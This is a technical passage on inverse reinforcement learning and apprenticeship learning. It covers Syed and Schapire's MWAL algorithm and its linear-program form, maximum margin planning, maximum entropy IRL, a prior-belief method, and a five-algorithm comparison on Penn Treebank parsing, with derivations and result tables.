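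Maximum likelihood took 332 seconds with the full recursion, 53 with the matrix inverse and 35 with the single step, and lost no reward with the faster methods. The matrix inverse solves the equation for $\psi$ directly and so gives the exact derivative almost everywhere, although Ratia and colleagues call it an approximation. The first two columns should therefore agree, but Syed and Schapire's algorithm scored −15,440 in one and −395 in the other, so a few disastrous moves can change these averages greatly. Maximum likelihood's scores are steadier and equal the expert's in all three columns.

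## Syed and Schapire's game between learner and reward

Abbeel and Ng's learner tries to match the expert, so it learns to drive badly from a bad driver. Syed and Schapire wanted a learner that could improve on poor demonstrations, and they needed only a small change in the assumptions. The designer must say whether more of each feature is good or bad. The learner can then look for a policy that has more of every good feature than the expert's policy does.

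### The game and its value

Features now lie between −1 and 1, and a bad thing such as a collision enters with a minus sign. The reward weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The set of all such weights is called the simplex. One player picks $w$ from the simplex, the other picks a mixed policy $\psi$, and the payoff is the learner's lead over the expert, $w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E$. The learner wants a large lead and the reward player a small one. Since the true weights are unknown, the learner prepares for the worst:

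$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\, \min_{w}\; \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big].$$

The worst weighting for a fixed policy puts all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. So $v^*$, the value of the game, is the largest lead that the learner can guarantee on every feature at once.

This value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of a zero-sum game does not depend on which player commits first, provided both may randomise. The theorem applies here because $\psi$ is a random choice among deterministic policies and $w$ has the form of a random choice among features. We can therefore assume that the reward player goes first. The learner can then respond to any weights with a policy that is optimal for them, which does at least as well as the expert's policy under those weights.

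On the three endless loops, A has feature expectations $(1,0)$, B has $(0,1)$, C has $(0,0)$ and the expert has $(0.6, 0.3)$. If the learner takes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, it exceeds the expert by $p - 0.6$ on the first feature and $0.7 - p$ on the second. At $p = 0.65$ both margins are 0.05. No mix can guarantee a larger margin, because under the weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ the best loop has value 0.5 and the expert has value 0.45. So $v^* = 0.05$, and the learner beats the expert by 0.05 under every allowed reward. The gain comes from the 10% of runs that the expert spends on loop C, which earns no reward.

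All of this depends on knowing each feature's sign, meaning whether it is good or bad. If the designer isn't sure, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for all $k$ features and adding one that is always zero gives $2k+1$ features, which can express every reward that Abbeel and Ng allow. It also forces $v^*$ to zero. The learner has to match the expert exactly on any uncertain feature, because the reward player would put all its weight on the negative copy if the learner had more of the feature than the expert, and on the original if it had less. With both signs of both features on the three loops, the only safe mix is the expert's own 60%, 30% and 10%.

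In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed (2010) treats the number of features as a measure of how little the learner knows about the reward. If there is only one feature and its sign is known, the learner knows the reward and only has to plan. At the other extreme, every state has a feature and its negative, so the learner knows nothing about the reward and has to mimic the expert.

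### The MWAL algorithm

The game has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, which is too many to write down. Freund and Schapire's multiplicative-weights method can still solve it if the learner can find a best response, which here is an ordinary planning problem. Syed and Schapire call the resulting algorithm MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. The user fixes the number of rounds $T$ in advance.

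1. Set $\beta = 1/\big(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}\big)$, which is slightly below 1, and give every feature a raw weight $W(i) = 1$.
2. Divide the raw weights by their sum to get $w_t$.
3. Forward step: compute a policy $\pi_t$ that is optimal for the reward $w_t \cdot \phi$.
4. Compute its feature expectations $\mu_t$.
5. Convert the lead on each feature into a score between 0 and 1:

$$x_t(i) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\big(\mu_t(i) - \hat\mu_E(i)\big) + 2}{4}.$$

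6. Inverse step: multiply each $W(i)$ by $\beta^{x_t(i)}$ and go back to step 2.
7. After $T$ rounds, return the mixed policy that gives each of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ probability $1/T$.

Because $\beta$ is below 1, a high score shrinks a feature's weight more than a low score does, so the reward gradually gives more weight to the features on which the learner does worse than the expert. The algorithm does not need to solve a quadratic program at any step.

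On the three loops, the weights start equal, so A and B tie. Suppose the planner picks A. Its scores on the two features are 0.6 and 0.425, so the first feature's weight falls relative to the second's, and B is best in the next round. B's scores are 0.35 and 0.675, which shifts the weights back toward A by more than the first round shifted them away. After 20 rounds the planner has picked A 13 times, B 7 times and C never, which is exactly the optimal mix of 65% A and 35% B. The weights are then equal again and the cycle repeats.

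MWAL is a dual method by the definitions in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), although that paper lists it as primal. The paper calls a method "dual" if the reward player follows a no-regret algorithm and the learner plays a best response, and "primal" if the roles are reversed. In the published MWAL, the reward player follows a no-regret algorithm and the learner best-responds. The pseudocode that the 2023 paper prints under Syed and Schapire's name instead has the learner planning against the average of all past rewards.

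### Why the average policy is good enough

The proof first bounds the reward player's regret. Take any fixed weights $w$ and measure how far $w_t$ is from them by the relative entropy $\mathrm{RE}_t = \sum_i w(i) \ln\big(w(i)/w_t(i)\big)$. As Syed shows, one update changes this distance by

$$\mathrm{RE}_{t+1} - \mathrm{RE}_t \;\le\; \ln(1/\beta)\; w \cdot x_t \;-\; (1-\beta)\; w_t \cdot x_t.$$

If the current weights let the learner score highly and $w$ would not have, the update moves towards $w$. The distance starts at no more than $\ln k$, because the first weights are uniform, and it can't go below zero. Adding up all $T$ rounds and inserting the chosen $\beta$ gives

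$$\frac1T\sum_t w_t \cdot x_t \;\le\; \frac1T \sum_t w \cdot x_t + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln k}{T}} + \frac{\ln k}{T}.$$

So the reward player does nearly as well as if it had known the best fixed reward from the start. The scores are the leads multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/4$ and shifted, so in units of value the regret is at most

$$r_T = \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{T}} + \frac{\ln k}{T}\right).$$

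The rest takes one line, much as *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* presents it. With $\mu_E$ exact,

$$v^* \;\le\; \frac1T \sum_t w_t \cdot (\mu_t - \mu_E) \;\le\; \min_w\, w \cdot \big(\mu(\psi) - \mu_E\big) + r_T \;\le\; V(\psi) - V(\pi_E) + r_T.$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi_t$ is a best response to $w_t$, and a best response always earns at least $v^*$. The second follows from the regret bound, because the average of the $\mu_t$ is $\mu(\psi)$. The last holds because the true weights are among the reward player's choices. Any other no-regret algorithm could replace multiplicative weights in this argument.

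Syed and Schapire's full theorem allows for errors at every stage. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon \quad\text{if}\quad T \ge \frac{9 \ln k}{2\,(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{1}{3}\left(\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon_F - \varepsilon_P - 2\varepsilon_H - \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

given enough demonstrations, whose number also grows only with $\ln k$. The terms are:

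- $\varepsilon_P$, how far the planner's policies fall short of optimal;
- $\varepsilon_F$, the error in each of the learner's estimated feature expectations;
- $\varepsilon_H$, the effect of cutting the demonstrations off after finitely many steps;
- $\varepsilon_R$, the reward per step that the features can't express.

The rest of $\varepsilon$ is split into three shares. One covers the reward player's regret, and two cover the error in $\hat\mu_E$, which enters the proof twice. Small errors can greatly increase the number of rounds $T$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, setting $\varepsilon_F = \varepsilon_P = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_H = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_R = 0.01$ uses up 0.6 of $\varepsilon$ and multiplies $T$ by 6.25.

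As with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the guarantee applies to the mix of policies, and picking a single policy that does as well requires knowing the true reward.

### Does it need fewer rounds?

Syed and Schapire say their algorithm needs $O(\ln k)$ rounds, compared with $O(k \ln k)$ for the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and they call this "a tremendous savings" when there are many features. The comparison looks less one-sided when the constants are included.

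The proof in Syed's thesis also has an error in the constant, because it drops the factor of 4 that undoes the scaling of the scores. Restoring that factor gives a bound of $72 \ln k/(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2$ rounds, 16 times the printed number. Much of the 72 comes from loose analysis, since a sharper textbook bound for the same update, with $\beta = \exp(-\sqrt{8 \ln k/T})$, reduces it to 8. The table assumes $\varepsilon(1-\gamma) = 0.1$ and no errors except in the estimate of the expert. For the projection version, it uses the bound without the logarithm and reserves half of $\varepsilon$ for error in that estimate.

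| Features | MWAL as printed | MWAL with the factor restored | MWAL with sharper tuning | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,300 | 149,000 | 16,600 | 4,000 |
| 64 | 16,800 | 269,000 | 29,900 | 25,600 |
| 1,000 | 28,000 | 448,000 | 49,700 | 400,000 |

MWAL has a better bound than the projection version only when there are many features. The crossover comes at about 36 features with the printed constant, 80 with the sharper tuning and 1,140 with the restored factor, so with 10 features the projection version has the better bound whichever constant one uses for MWAL. Unknown signs don't change this much, because going from 64 features to 129 raises MWAL's bound by only 17%.

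*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* states that a method built on a no-regret algorithm needs at least about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach high accuracy, while with away steps the number grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The first limit is for the worst possible sequence of scores, and a planner's answers may produce an easier one. On the three loops, the share of A after $T$ rounds is never more than $0.6/T$ from the ideal 65%, so the error falls like $1/T$.

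### The driving results

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL against the projection version on a simulated three-lane highway. The three features were speed (½, ¾ or 1), not colliding (½, or 0 during a collision) and staying on the road (½, or 0 when off it). The fast expert drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. A third test had no expert, which MWAL handles by setting $\mu_E = 0$ and maximising the policy's worst-case value.

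| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection version reproduced both experts' driving, including their faults. MWAL ignored the bad expert and drove sensibly, but after watching the fast expert it still hit a car every two seconds. Syed explains that it won't slow down because the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case any slower driver would score worse than the expert. Most people would accept a little less speed for far fewer crashes, but a learner can't do this if it plans for the worst possible reward.

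The guarantee explains less of this table than it seems to, because in both tests several policies tied for the best worst case and MWAL happened to return a good one. The fast expert already drives at top speed, so no policy can beat the expert on that feature, and $v^* = 0$. A learner that copied the expert's 1.1 collisions per second would also achieve $v^*$. Without an expert, driving slowly and safely scores ½ on every feature, and driving at medium speed scores ¾, ½ and ½, so the two have the same worst case.

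Syed's thesis offers a reason. A *lexicographic* optimum first makes the smallest lead as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Syed proves that multiplicative weights converge to such a solution if no two of its leads are equal. In that case the last policy is eventually good enough without the mix. On the three loops both leads are 0.05, so the condition fails, and the last policy is just A or B.

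A variant of the loops example shows how MWAL breaks ties. Suppose the designer is sure that the first feature is good but unsure about the second, and so includes the second with both signs. Now $v^* = 0$, and the learner must take B exactly 30% of the time. It may divide the other 70% between A and C in any way that gives A at least 60%. Both the expert's mix and a mix of 70% A and 30% B meet these conditions, but the latter is better whenever the true reward gives the first feature any weight. MWAL approaches this better mix because the weight it puts on the first feature never quite reaches zero, so A always outscores C and the planner never picks C.

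### The same game as one linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solve the game without a loop. A policy's feature expectations are linear in its occupancy measure $d$, so the learner can maximise its smallest lead, $B$, directly:

$$\max_{B,\,d}\; B \quad \text{subject to} \quad B \le \sum_{s,a} \phi_i(s)\, d(s,a) - \hat\mu_E(i) \;\text{ for every feature } i,$$

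$$\sum_a d(s,a) = D(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} d(s',a)\, P(s \mid s',a) \;\text{ for every state } s, \qquad d \ge 0.$$

The second line contains the usual constraints on occupancy measures, so the solution converts into one ordinary policy, with no need to choose among several at random at the start. If every entry of $\hat\mu_E$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the policy's value is at least $V(\pi_E) + v^* - 2\varepsilon$. The inverse and forward steps have merged into a single optimisation with no intermediate rewards.

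Syed and colleagues timed the linear program on gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, with an optimal expert. They measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's value, averaged over 10 trials. MWAL planned with policy iteration. MWAL-Dual solved a linear program in every round, which gave the occupancy measures needed to merge the mix of policies into a single one.

| Grid | Features | MWAL (seconds) | MWAL-Dual (seconds) | One linear program (seconds) |
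|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

The single program was the fastest everywhere, but its lead varied a lot. It was 126 times faster than MWAL with 2,304 features, but only 2.5 times faster on the largest grid. MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but its running time grew almost in proportion to that number because each round computes one expectation per feature.

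The linear program is faster than MWAL, but it needs every transition probability written out, and the largest grid already has 262,144 state-action pairs. MWAL can use any planning or reinforcement learning method for its forward step, including ones that work from a simulator. Syed and colleagues quote a worst-case time for a typical linear-program solver that grows as the problem's size to the power 3.5, though solvers are usually much faster in practice.

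The linear program also does not favor the better policies among tied solutions. In the variant of the loops with an uncertain second feature, a solver may return the expert's own mix, including its wasted runs. Syed and colleagues saw this effect in the driving simulator. They built three experts, each the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the others, so $v^*$ was zero for each. They then scored the learned policies under 10,000 randomly drawn rewards.

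| Expert is best at | Expert's value | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

MWAL gained roughly two and a half to four times as much over the expert as the linear program did, although the two have the same guarantee. (The scale is puzzling, because no policy could average more than 6.67 in this simulator with weights that add up to 1. The random weights were probably larger, so only the comparisons within a row mean much.) Syed speculates in his thesis that MWAL's lexicographic behaviour explains its larger gain, which fits the zero game values. If so, a simple fix is to add a second linear program that keeps every lead at $B$ or above and maximises their total. On the loops this picks 70% A and 30% B.

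### When the transitions are unknown

MWAL and the linear program both assume a known environment. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to run MWAL when the transition probabilities are also unknown. The learner estimates them from the demonstrations, but trusts the estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often. In its model, all other pairs lead to a "dead state" from which there is no return. This discourages the learner from taking actions it has little or no data on, and it barely lowers the expert's value in the model because the expert rarely takes those actions.

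According to the sketch, this adds only a term of order $\varepsilon$ to the error. That can hold only if $v^*$ is the value of the game in the pessimistic model. If an expert on the three loops always took C, the demonstrations would not show where A and B lead, and no learner could use them to gain the available advantage over the expert. So when the transitions are unknown, the learner can improve on the expert only by recombining moves that the expert made often. The number of demonstrations in the bound also grows with $|S|^3|A|$, which is about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ for Abbeel and Ng's 128-by-128 grid, so the result shows what is possible in principle.

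### A prior guess at the whole reward

Knowing the sign of each feature is a crude kind of prior knowledge. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the designer supply a guess, possibly wrong, at the entire reward, and use no features. They work with costs, but rewards work the same way. Let $r$ list the reward of every state-action pair, each between −1 and 1, let $\hat r$ be the guess, and let $d$ and $d_E$ be the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, each scaled to sum to 1. The scaled value of the learner's policy $\pi$ is then $V_r(\pi) = r \cdot d$.

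Inverse optimisation takes an observed solution and looks for an objective that would make it optimal. Here the solution is the expert's $d_E$ and the optimisation problem is the planning linear program. By linear programming theory, $d_E$ is optimal for $r$ exactly when each state can be assigned a value such that no action's reward plus expected future value exceeds the value of its state, and the two are equal for every action the expert uses. Among the rewards that meet this condition, Junca and Leiva would pick the one closest to $\hat r$.

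An expert who makes mistakes passes the test only under rewards that treat the mistakes as harmless, such as zero everywhere. So they relax it and solve

$$\min_{r}\;\; \alpha\,\|r - \hat r\|_2^2 \;+\; \Big[\max_\pi V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_E)\Big].$$

The bracket is the expert's shortfall under $r$, and $\alpha$ sets how much to trust the guess. With $\alpha = 0$, this is Syed and Schapire's game, except that the reward player may choose any reward in the box. The box contains the negative of every reward in it, so the learner has to match the expert. A positive $\alpha$ lets the learner try to outperform the expert, as the known signs did in MWAL.

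Swapping the minimum and the maximum makes the role of $\alpha$ clearer. For a given learner, the best reply is $r = \hat r + (d_E - d)/(2\alpha)$, which raises the reward wherever the expert goes more often than the learner. As long as this stays inside the box, the learner ends up maximising

$$\hat r \cdot (d - d_E) - \frac{\|d - d_E\|_2^2}{4\alpha}.$$

In other words, it plans for the guessed reward and pays a penalty for straying from the expert.

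The reasoning behind $v^* \ge 0$ also gives a guarantee here. The learner could always copy the expert, which would make the swapped objective zero, so an exact solution satisfies

$$V_r(\pi) \ge V_r(\pi_E) - \alpha\,\|r - \hat r\|_2^2$$

for every reward in the box, including the true one. If the guess is perfect, the learner is at least as good as the expert. If it is poor, the loss is limited, but the squared errors add up over all state-action pairs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a guess that is off by 0.1 in each of 1,000 pairs allows a loss of 1, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1.

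Junca and Leiva solve the problem by stochastic mirror descent. In each iteration the program samples a few state-action pairs, some from the expert and some from the learner's current $d$, and simulates one step from each. It then nudges the reward, the state values and $d$. There is no planner inside the loop, so an iteration is very cheap, but there are many of them. The bound is the larger of two terms, of order

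$$\frac{\alpha^2 |S|^3 |A|^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|S||A| \log(|S||A|)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the first term disappears, so using a prior makes the optimisation harder. On average, the approximate solution comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective value.

The first test was a shop that stocks up to 15 units of one product, with random demand averaging 10. The true order cost, holding cost and sale price were 3, 0.5 and 15, and the best policy restocks to 14 units. The expert acted as if these values were 5, 8 and 15, and so kept too little stock. The prior guess was 4, 2 and 14. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learned policy matched the best one except at the five highest stock levels. The recovered values were 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, so the order cost was closer to the truth than the prior guess, but the holding cost was further from it.

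Junca and Leiva don't report how well a policy planned from the guess alone would have done, so it's hard to say how much the demonstrations contributed. In another test, they use the true costs as the guess and vary $\alpha$. The learned costs approach the true ones as $\alpha$ grows, which is almost inevitable when the guess is already correct.

The gridworld test is more informative because the guess there marked only a random half of the obstacles and half of the goals. Moderate values of $\alpha$ gave a cleaner map of the costs than $\alpha = 0$, although the policy at $\alpha = 0.001$ and $0.005$ was much the same as without any prior. Large values erased obstacles that the guess had missed and the expert rarely went near.

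## Five reward-learning loops tested on one parsing task

The papers that introduced these algorithms use different notation, tasks and scores, so their results are hard to compare. In 2009 Neu and Szepesvári wrote five reward-learning algorithms in a common form and used each to train the same parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The five are MWAL, policy matching, maximum margin planning, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

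### One update for all five

In every case the inverse step has the form

$$w \leftarrow g\big(g^{-1}(w) + \alpha\,\Delta\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Delta$ is the direction of the step. With $g(x) = x$, the algorithm adds the step to the weights. With $g(x) = e^x$, it multiplies each weight by the exponential of its step, so positive weights stay positive. The direction comes from a measure of dissimilarity between learner and expert, which the algorithm tries to reduce. In the table, $\mu_w$ stands for the feature expectations of the optimal policy for $w$.

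| Algorithm | Dissimilarity | $\Delta$ | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | $\lVert\mu_w - \mu_E\rVert_2$ | $\beta(\mu_E - \mu_w - w)$ | additive |
| MWAL | $w\cdot(\mu_w - \mu_E)$, with $w \ge 0$ | $\mu_E - \mu_w$ | multiplicative |
| Policy matching | squared gap in action probabilities | minus its gradient | additive |
| Maximum margin | $w\cdot\mu_\ell + L(\pi_\ell) - w\cdot\mu_E + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ | $\mu_E - \mu_\ell - \lambda w$ | additive |
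| Maximum entropy | $\log Z(w) - w\cdot\mu_E$ | $\mu_E - \mu_P$ | additive |

Here $\beta$ is the projection version's own step size. The vectors $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_P$ are also feature expectations of the learner, but maximum margin planning computes $\mu_\ell$ for a distorted reward, and the maximum entropy method computes $\mu_P$ for a random choice among trajectories.

Without its loss $L$ and penalty $\lambda$, maximum margin planning steps in the direction $\mu_E - \mu_w$. Neu and Szepesvári call this the perceptron algorithm, after a classic method for training classifiers, and tested it as a sixth method. Taking the same steps multiplicatively, with the signs of the weights known, gives MWAL. Restoring the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ and using the step size $\beta$ gives the projection version.

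Some of the dissimilarities are easier to minimise than others. The one for MWAL and the perceptron is convex, because the best achievable value under $w$ is a maximum of linear functions. *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (2023) shows that, for a related objective, subgradient steps that return to the allowed set of weights come within any $\varepsilon$ of the minimum in finitely many rounds. But $w = 0$ is always a minimum if it is allowed, so Syed and Schapire make the weights add up to 1. Policy matching has no such guarantee, since its objective can have local minima.

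The projection version's entry is misleading, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is for a *mix* of policies, whereas $\mu_w$ belongs to a single policy.

### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted to teach outdoor robots which ground to cross. A planner can quickly find the lowest-cost path across a map, but someone must first turn slope, vegetation and colour into costs. Their method learns those costs from example paths, often on several maps at once.

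It starts from a loss $\ell(s,a)$, which says how bad it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ when the expert did something else. On a map, the loss could be 1 for every cell that the expert's path avoids. Let $L(\pi)$ be the total expected loss of a policy. The method looks for small weights under which the expert beats every other policy by at least that policy's loss:

$$w \cdot \mu_E + \zeta \;\ge\; w \cdot \mu(\pi) + L(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

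A policy that differs slightly from the expert's only has to score slightly worse, while a very different one has to score much worse. The slack $\zeta$ allows violations at a price. For any $w$, the smallest slack that works is the largest violation, so the whole problem becomes

$$\min_w\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + \max_\pi\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi) + L(\pi)\big] - w \cdot \mu_E.$$

With several maps, the method averages the last two terms over them. Because the loss adds up over states and actions just as the reward does, an ordinary planner can find the maximum. Each round has three steps:

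1. Add the loss to the current reward, giving $w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \ell(s,a)$.
2. Forward step: find the best policy $\pi_\ell$ for this sum and its feature expectations $\mu_\ell$.
3. Inverse step: replace $w$ by $w + \alpha(\mu_E - \mu_\ell - \lambda w)$.

Step 2, called loss-augmented planning, gives the learner a bonus for mistakes, so the expert's policy scores highest only if its reward exceeds that of other policies by a margin. After training, the robot plans with the reward alone.

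The 2004 max-margin algorithm ended with zero reward on the three loops, and the loss in maximum margin planning prevents this. The expert takes A, B and C in 60%, 30% and 10% of runs, so let each loop's loss be the share of runs in which the expert chose another loop, which gives 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. From $w = 0$, the planner picks C because it has the largest loss, and the first step moves $w$ in the direction $(0.6, 0.3)$. The minimum is at $w = (0.5, 0.2)$, where reward plus loss is 0.9 for every loop. The learned reward ranks A above B and B above C, so a planner using it always picks A.

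The objective is convex with kinks, and the penalty $\lambda$ makes it strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola. If no subgradient is longer than $B$, Ratliff and colleagues show that a constant step size $\alpha \le 1/\lambda$ gives

$$\|w_t - w^*\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-\alpha\lambda)^t\,\|w_0 - w^*\|_2^2 + \frac{\alpha B^2}{\lambda}.$$

The first term shrinks geometrically, but the second doesn't shrink. Halving $\alpha$ halves the second term and roughly doubles the number of rounds. Step sizes proportional to $1/t$ reach the minimum, but more slowly.

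Reaching the minimum limits the learner's loss, which measures how far it departs from the expert. The learner's policy $\pi$ is optimal under $w$, so $w \cdot \mu(\pi) \ge w \cdot \mu_E$, and its loss can't exceed the largest violation. On the loops the limit is 0.54 and the loss of A is 0.4. Unlike the guarantees of Abbeel and Ng or Syed and Schapire, this limit doesn't directly concern the true reward. Ratliff and colleagues say they aim to mimic the expert's output, whether or not the expert is maximising some reward.

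Their own tests were on route planning. The method learned to keep to roads from one example path on a satellite image, and to hide among trees from another. It then planned similar routes in a region it hadn't seen. They also trained a classifier to predict the next move from laser data collected by a helicopter. It was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the expert's much less well.

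### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many mixes of policies can match the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns whichever one it happens to reach. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose among them by a general rule from statistics, which is to take the highest-entropy distribution that fits the data because it adds no assumptions beyond the data.

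Suppose first that transitions are deterministic. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory and $\phi(\tau)$ the sum of the features along it. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau) = \mu_E$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. Giving the feature constraints the multipliers $w$ and setting the derivative to zero leads to

$$P_w(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau')}.$$

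The multipliers act as reward weights. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e$ times as likely.

To find $w$, the method maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, or equivalently minimises $J(w) = \log Z(w) - w\cdot\mu_E$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the average of $\phi(\tau)$ under $P_w$, so

$$\nabla J(w) = \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) - \mu_E = \mu_P - \mu_E.$$

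The inverse step raises the weight of any feature the expert collects more of than the model. At the minimum, both collect the same amount of each feature, so the matching argument applies. This produces a single stochastic policy, with no need to mix policies afterwards.

At $w = 0$, each of the three loops has probability one third, so the first step is in the direction $(0.6 - 0.333,\; 0.3 - 0.333) = (0.267, -0.033)$. The minimum is at $w = (\ln 6, \ln 3) = (1.79, 1.10)$, which makes the odds 6 to 3 to 1, the same as the expert's. Maximum margin planning learns from this imperfect expert to always take A, while the maximum entropy method reproduces how often the expert takes each loop, including the wasted runs on C.

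The second derivative of $J$ is the covariance matrix of $\phi(\tau)$, which is never negative in any direction. The objective is therefore convex and, unlike the maximum margin objective, smooth. Gradient descent with a small enough constant step size then approaches the lowest possible value. If the curvature also stays above some positive number, the weights converge at a linear rate, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) shows for a version with many interacting agents. However, there may be no finite weights that reach the lowest value. Every loop has positive probability under $P_w$, so if the expert never took C, the weights on A and B would grow forever. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

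Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the goal, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state, because listing every trajectory is possible only in tiny problems. The ratios of these sums are the action probabilities, which a forward pass uses to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

For random transitions, the 2008 paper uses an approximation that multiplies $e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}$ by the probability of the transitions along $\tau$. Gleave and Toyer explain that this makes the model risk-seeking, because a large enough reward outweighs any odds against it. Suppose a safe route earns 5, and a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's weight is $0.01\,e^{10} + 0.99 = 221$ and the safe route's is $e^5 = 148$, so the model gambles 60% of the time, even though the gamble's average reward is only 0.1. *Maximum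 causal entropy*, a later version, averages the reward over the outcomes before exponentiating, and gambles less than 1% of the time.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithm also computes its gradient only approximately when transitions are random. They give an exact version, which learned better rewards in their experiments, and a cleaner derivation of the 2008 distribution. The distribution is unchanged, so it still favors risky actions.

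*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares maximum likelihood with a min-max objective, which subtracts the expert's observed reward from the best achievable reward plus an entropy bonus. The two are equivalent when transitions are deterministic. With random transitions and finitely many demonstrations, only the min-max objective is guaranteed to stay convex.

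### A sentence as a Markov decision process

A context-free grammar has rules that split a phrase into smaller phrases or replace it with a word. Each rule has a score, and a parse tree's score is the sum of the scores of the rules it uses. The parser returns the tree with the highest score.

Neu and Szepesvári treat building the parse tree as a Markov decision process. A state is a partly built tree, an action applies a rule to an unfinished phrase, and the reward is the rule's score. In their example, "It was love at first sight", the tree so far might have "It" as a noun phrase and the rest as a verb phrase. One action splits the verb phrase into the verb "was" and the noun phrase "love at first sight". Another splits it into the shorter verb phrase "was love" and the prepositional phrase "at first sight". Each action leads to exactly one next state.

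The expert is the linguist who drew the correct tree. There is one feature per rule, so the feature expectations are the average number of times each rule appears in a tree. Wherever the linguist and the parser used different rules, the perceptron raises the score of the linguist's rule and lowers the score of the parser's.

The forward step is a standard parsing algorithm that finds the best tree exactly, in time proportional to the cube of the sentence length. The finished tree doesn't record the order in which the linguist applied the rules, so Neu and Szepesvári assume that the linguist always expanded the leftmost unfinished phrase first.

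### The experiment

The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with hand-annotated parse trees. Neu and Szepesvári used sentences of up to 15 words, with sections 2–21 for training, 22 for development and 23 for testing. Their grammar was deliberately simple, with 3,392 weights to learn. Each algorithm made 100 passes through the training data, and they kept the weights that did best on the development section. Together, the runs took about 30,000 hours of processor time.

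The baseline scores each rule by how often the linguists used it to expand that type of phrase. This is behavioural cloning's counting formula with the type of phrase in place of the state, but the parser still searches for the best whole tree.

The main score, F1, combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases it finds. "Error reduction" is the fraction of the baseline's shortfall from 100% that a method removes. The last two columns come from ten-fold cross-validation on sections 2–22, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats for each tenth. Standard deviations are in brackets.

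| Method | F1 on section 23, with penalty | Error reduction | Cross-validated F1, no penalty | Cross-validated F1, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.47 | | 86.12 (0.80) | 86.12 (0.80) |
| Perceptron | 86.73 | 14.55% | 87.86 (0.61) | 87.25 (0.75) |
| MWAL | 87.02 | 16.42% | 87.84 (0.73) | 86.09 (0.95) |
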